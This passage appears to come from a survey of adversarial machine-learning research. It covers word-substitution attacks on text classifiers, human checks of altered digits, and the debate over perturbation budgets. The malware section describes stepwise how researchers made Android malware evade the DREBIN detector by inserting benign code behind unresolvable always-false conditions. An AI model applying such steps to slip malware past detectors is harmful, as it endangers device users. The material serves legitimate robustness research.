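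They searched for replacements without using gradients. Their main target was a network that judged whether film reviews were positive or negative, and the attacker could see only its outputs. The attack changes one word at a time:

1. Pick a word at random, favouring words with many close synonyms.
2. Find its eight nearest neighbours in a set of embeddings adjusted to place synonyms together, and discard any that are too far away.
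3. Keep the four that best fit the surrounding words, according to a language model.
4. Insert the one that most raises the probability of the wrong answer.

A genetic algorithm applies this procedure to 60 versions of the review at once. In each generation it picks pairs of versions, favouring those closest to fooling the network, mixes each pair's words at random and changes one more word in each result. It stops after at most 20 generations.

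The attack succeeded on 97% of the reviews and changed 14.7% of the words on average. Changing words one after another, without the population of competing versions, succeeded only 52% of the time and changed 19% of the words. In one example, the attack switched the network's answer from negative to positive by changing "terrible" to "horrific", "kids" to "youngsters", and a few other words.

Shorter texts were harder to attack. Alzantot and colleagues also tested their attack on a network that predicts whether one sentence follows from another, changing only the second sentence. That sentence averaged nine words, while the reviews had up to 100. The success rate fell to 70%, and the attack had to change 23% of the words, or about two per sentence. The two tasks differ in other ways, but the result fits the idea that an attacker benefits from having many inputs to change.

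Audio resembles images more than text or programs do, because an attacker is similarly free to make small changes. A recording consists of thousands of values per second, and an attacker can add faint noise to all of them. In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) compared attacks on several kinds of input and found that gradients can be traced back to the input for audio, as they can for images. A detector for programs typically extracts a list of features first, and gradients can be traced back only to those features, not to the program itself.

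### Easier to keep valid

Almost any grid of numbers from 0 to 255 is a picture, even if it shows only static. After an attack computes and rounds the new pixel values, the attacker only has to save them as an image file. An attack on a program's features produces only a description of a program, so the attacker still has to build a program that matches it.

Pierazzi and colleagues describe this gap with a function φ that turns an object z into its features, x = φ(z). The attacker computes a change δ to the features, then looks for a change T to the real object that produces it. The actual result is often

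φ(T(z)) = x + δ + η

where η stands for side-effect features, which the attacker didn't want but had to add to keep the object working. A new call to the operating system, for instance, may need valid parameters and additional code.

Suppose a linear detector gives an app a score of 2, and anything above 0 counts as malware. An attacker adds a feature with a weight of −2.5, which should lower the score to −0.5. But the code for this feature also adds two others, with weights of 0.4 and 0.3. The final score is 0.2, so the detector still catches the app.

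Pierazzi and colleagues prove that an attack on the real object can exist only if an attack on its features does. They also prove that the attacker is certain to succeed if an attack on the features exists and every permitted change to the features corresponds to a valid object. Image files meet the second condition because the attacker can set each pixel independently. An attacker who has to print the picture and put it in front of a camera no longer has that control.

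Side-effect features arise mainly in attacks on software. In the comparison by Pierazzi and colleagues, η is zero for the attacks on images, audio and text. Replacing a word changes only that word, but the new sentence may be ungrammatical or mean something else, which is why Alzantot and colleagues needed synonyms and a language model.

Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) point out in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* that attacks designed for images often break the rules that tabular data must follow. A table of network connections might use three columns for the protocol, with a 1 for the protocol in use and a 0 for the other two. An attack that may change each value by 0.6 could turn (1, 0, 0) into (0.4, 0.6, 0), which describes no possible connection. Their testing tool, AURORA, can repair such a record by setting the highest value to 1 and the others to 0,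 which gives (0, 1, 0), a valid entry for a different protocol.

AURORA also gives less weight to attacks that change a record too much. It measures how far the altered record is from the original and compares this with a threshold:

2C + Σⱼ |median of numerical column j|

C is the number of features that record a category, such as the protocol. Switching a category changes two columns, one from 1 to 0 and the other from 0 to 1, so the first term alone allows every category in the record to be switched. An altered record could therefore differ in all its categories and still count as fully realistic, because a total distance doesn't measure whether a combination of entries makes sense.

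### A working program that still evades detection

The need to produce a working program might protect malware detectors. To find out, Pierazzi and colleagues attacked DREBIN's original linear detector for Android apps, using a newer collection of about 170,000 apps. They assumed an attacker who knew all the detector's weights. Their attack adds pieces of real, harmless apps to the malware:

1. Find the 500 features that count most strongly towards "harmless".
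2. For each feature, cut five pieces of code that contain it out of harmless apps, along with whatever that code needs to work.
3. Put each piece into a minimal test app to see which features it really adds, and leave out any piece that makes an app look more malicious overall.
4. For each malicious app, rank the pieces by how much they would lower its score, and select from the top until the predicted score counts as harmless.
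5. Insert all the selected pieces into the app and check the detector's answer again.

The inserted code never runs, because it sits behind a condition that is always false. Software that cleans up unused code would normally delete it, so the attack writes the condition in a form that such software can't easily resolve. The attack by Grosse and colleagues lacked this protection. Pierazzi and colleagues note that a defender could detect and remove the permissions it added to the manifest, because the app never uses them.

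Every app that the attack managed to build evaded the detector, not counting apps on which the code-editing software failed with an error. Inserting the code usually took less than 100 seconds per app and never more than about 33 minutes. The researchers installed and started the altered apps on an emulator, a simulated phone, though this doesn't test everything an app can do.

The attack also defeated Sec-SVM, a version of the detector that spreads its weights more evenly so that an attacker has to add more features. The attack did have to add more, but the resulting apps were similar in size and other statistics to those made to fool the original detector. Because the attacker copied whole pieces of code, adding more features took little extra effort, so assuming a limit on the number of changed features had overstated Sec-SVM's protection.

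Keeping the program valid made the attack much more complicated to design but did not prevent it. The evidence covers only linear detectors whose weights the attacker knew. Still, although malware is harder to alter than a picture, a malware detector isn't necessarily harder to fool than an image classifier.

### Easier to check

People almost always agree on which digit an ordinary image shows. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, asked 40 people to label digits. Everyone gave the same answer on 98 of 100 unaltered digits, and more than 90% agreed on the other two.

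Checking an altered text takes more effort than checking an altered image and leaves more doubt. Alzantot and colleagues gave 20 volunteers 100 altered film reviews, and 92.3% of the answers matched the original verdict. They don't report how often the volunteers agreed on unaltered reviews, so some of the remaining 7.7% may come from reviews that were already ambiguous. The volunteers also rated how similar the altered reviews were to the originals, with an average of 2.23 on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different). That is close to the middle of the scale, so the paper's description of the difference as "small" seems generous.

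No general method can decide whether two programs do the same thing. Researchers can only run tests, and a program may pass them all and still behave differently in some other situation. Silva and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with tables, where a small change may break a rule of the data without an analyst noticing.

An image classifier's answers are also easy to score, because each is one label from a fixed list. A language model that answers in free text may refuse a harmful request, comply with part of it, or write something that sounds like compliance but is useless. Researchers must decide which of these answers count as successful attacks before they can report a success rate, and they may disagree.

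### Distance and sight

Although people can easily judge whether an altered picture still shows the same thing, most experiments on images didn't ask them to, because there could be 10,000 pictures to check for every attack. Instead, researchers limit the distance between the original and the altered picture and assume that the true class stays the same. This assumption can fail because a small distance may separate pictures that people would label differently. The limit can also exclude pictures that look like the original but are a large distance from it.

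Shifting a digit sideways by one pixel shows the first problem. If a white vertical stroke 20 pixels tall on a black background moves one pixel sideways, 20 pixels turn black on one side and 20 turn white on the other. The L0 distance is then 40, the L2 distance is √40, or about 6.3, and the L∞ distance is 1. Carlini and Wagner's untargeted attack on digits needed an average L2 change of only 1.36, yet the shift doesn't change the stroke's meaning. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, use such a shift as an example of a subtle change that is large for most images by any of these measures. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) makes the same point about slight rotations.

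Images of different digits can be closer together than this. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) looked for the nearest pairs of MNIST digits from different classes, leaving out the 1s because many of them look like 7s. One 7 and one 9 had an L2 distance of 3.21, about half that of the shifted stroke. Their L∞ distance was 0.996, because at least one pixel was almost white in one digit and almost black in the other. An L∞ limit of 0.3 therefore prevents an attacker from changing one of these digits into the other, which helps explain why Goodfellow preferred L∞.

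But an attacker isn't limited to digits that someone has already written. Tramèr and colleagues looked for changes within a typical budget that would make people see a different digit. Their automatic method has three main steps:

1. Take a test digit, such as an 8, and collect the training digits from all the other classes.
2. Rotate and shift these slightly to find the one that matches the test digit most closely, perhaps a 3.
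3. Change the test digit towards the match, as far as the budget allows. For L0, divide the differences into groups of pixels and try changing only some of them.

One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand, using an image editor that enforced the limit on how much an image could change. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of the people who saw the altered digit gave it the same new label.

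| Distance and budget | Method | People agreed on a new label |
|---|---|---|
| L0, about 26 changed pixels on average when successful | Automatic | 55% |
| L∞, ε = 0.3 | Automatic | 21% |
| L∞, ε = 0.3 | By hand | 26% |
| L∞, ε = 0.4 | Automatic | 37% |
| L∞, ε = 0.4 | By hand | 88% |

In contrast to the L0 result, the saliency map attack could change up to 112 pixels while people still read about 90% of the digits correctly. For people as well as networks, which pixels change matters more than how many. At ε = 0.4, the attacker can darken a white pixel to 0.6 and brighten a black one to 0.4, which leaves little contrast in the strokes the attacker wants to hide. A person choosing the changes by hand did much better than the algorithm.

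If an altered 3 now looks like a 5, a classifier that still answers "3" is wrong, but the standard test of robust accuracy counts its answer as correct. Tramèr and colleagues examined a network mathematically proven to keep at least 87% accuracy at ε = 0.4. On their 100 automatically altered digits, the network gave the original label 96% of the time, but its answers matched the labels people gave the altered versions only 63% of the time. On the digits altered by hand, its answers matched people's labels 12% of the time. The proof is valid, but the accuracy it guarantees is measured against the original labels, even where they no longer fit the pictures.

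Networks trained to resist attacks did worse than an ordinary one on the automatically generated ε = 0.3 examples that had changed people's answers. The ordinary network's answers matched people's 33% of the time, while those of the PGD-trained network from Mądry and colleagues never did. The sample was small, since only about 21 of the 100 altered digits qualified, but networks trained to resist larger changes generally matched people's answers less often. Training a network to ignore every change up to a certain size also teaches it to ignore some changes that alter people's answers.

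Photographs have the same problem in principle. In one ImageNet example from Tramèr and colleagues, an L2 change of 19 replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise of the same size was imperceptible. For CIFAR-10, they cite a 2018 finding by Sharif and colleagues that L∞ changes of 25/255 could reliably mislead people about what a picture showed. The standard CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 is about a third of that, so the problem is much less likely to affect results at this budget than those for digits at 0.3 or 0.4.

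### Looking for a better distance

A distance that always matched people's judgement would have to place every picture closer to all the pictures of its own class than to any picture of another class. Tramèr and colleagues show that finding such a distance is as hard as classifying the pictures correctly. With such a distance, a programmer could classify every picture correctly by storing one labelled example of each class and giving each new picture the label of the nearest example.

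Researchers can still look for a better approximation of how alike two pictures look to people. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) uses a measure called LPIPS, which passes both pictures through a neural network and compares the network's internal values. The designers of LPIPS set the weights for this comparison using people's judgements of which pictures looked alike. But a distance based on a neural network can itself be attacked. *E-LPIPS* (2019) constructs pairs of pictures that look different to people but have a small LPIPS distance, then makes the measure more robust by averaging over many random transformations of the pictures.

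According to *Perceptually Constrained Adversarial Attacks* (2021), Sharif and colleagues found that measures designed to follow human perception can also fail on rotated or shifted pictures. *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) uses no distance measure. Each round of its search only requires choosing the few candidates that look most like the original, so a person can do it, but this would take far too long for a test set of thousands of pictures.

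Gilmer and colleagues point out that what people notice also depends on how long they have to look and whether they have a reason to search for differences. Perturbations may even fool people who have very little time. The claim that anyone can check an altered picture therefore applies only to people who can look at it properly, as the volunteers in the digit studies could.

### Whether attackers need small changes

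Gilmer and colleagues had a more basic objection to small budgets. Many papers presented invisible changes as a security threat, but Gilmer's group could not find a convincing real case in which an attacker needed the change to be invisible. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match has to get past software that detects copyrighted video, but viewers will put up with cropping or a border around the picture. A spammer can design an image from scratch instead of subtly altering an existing one. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over with less skill than it takes to compute a pattern of stickers.

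They made the same objection to research on malware, finding it implausible that malware authors would start from a randomly chosen program and limit themselves to a few changes in the detector's feature list. The objection applies to Grosse and colleagues' limit of 20 added features, which Pierazzi and colleagues later criticised too.

An attacker may not need to alter a picture at all. In the "test set attack" described by Gilmer and colleagues, the attacker submits ordinary pictures until the classifier gets one wrong. This is easier when a defence lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures, as PGD training did for the CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues.

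Gilmer and colleagues tested a strong defence, the PGD-trained MNIST network, against two kinds of visible change. The first attack changed only background pixels more than two steps from any bright part of the digit, and reduced the network's accuracy to zero. The second drew a line across the digit at a random position and angle, and tried again if the network still answered correctly. It needed no knowledge of the network and found an error in a median of six queries. The digit remained readable in both cases, but the changes were far larger than those the network had been trained to resist.

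The argument for small budgets is that they make testing simple. Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper, had helped introduce the L∞ budget in 2014. The paper explains that he and his colleagues intended it as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and hoped that a solution would carry over to harder problems. If the change is small enough, the altered picture can keep the original label, so a computer can test thousands of pictures without anyone having to relabel them. *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (2018) keeps the L∞ budget for a similar reason, though it acknowledges that such distances don't measure perceptual similarity adequately.

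Gilmer and colleagues reply that the hoped-for solution has not appeared. The best defences are trained directly against the chosen budget and don't seem to protect against other kinds of change. The group's attacks with lines and backgrounds support this for digits. But the objection concerns the results' relevance to security. A classifier that changes its answer because of a difference nobody can see has made a mistake, whether or not an attacker would ever exploit it.

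In a separate section of the paper, Goodfellow disagrees with his co-authors about how to weigh errors on ordinary pictures against errors under attack. He argues that the weighting depends on how often attacks occur. Suppose a defence lowers accuracy on ordinary photographs by 7.9 points and raises accuracy under attack by 42.3 points, as PGD training did for the CIFAR-10 network. The gain outweighs the loss once more than 7.9/(7.9 + 42.3), or about 16%, of the pictures come from an attacker. This calculation assumes that the attacker stays within the budget, which Gilmer and colleagues doubt.
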